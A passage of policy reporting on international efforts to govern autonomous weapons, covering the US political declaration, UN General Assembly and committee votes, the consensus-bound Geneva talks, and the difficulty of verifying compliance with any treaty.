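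The political declaration changed little for the United States, which already had similar rules in Directive 3000.09. It may have mattered more to countries with no such rules, but it does not require them to report what they changed. An early version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed it before other countries joined in November 2023, and the Seoul summit later adopted a similar commitment.

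Support has since weakened among the countries that matter most. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three opponents. When a similar resolution came to a UN committee in November 2025, the United States also voted against it. These resolutions are not binding. Separate talks in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons, could produce binding rules, and negotiators had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. But those talks work by consensus, so any country can block a text, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

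Checking compliance would be difficult even with a treaty. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a drone's software can be changed after they examine it. Governments could more easily show one another that they have a working review process by sharing how many systems it has examined and rejected. The A Coruña text encourages countries to share information about their national oversight, but only where they consider this consistent with their national security.
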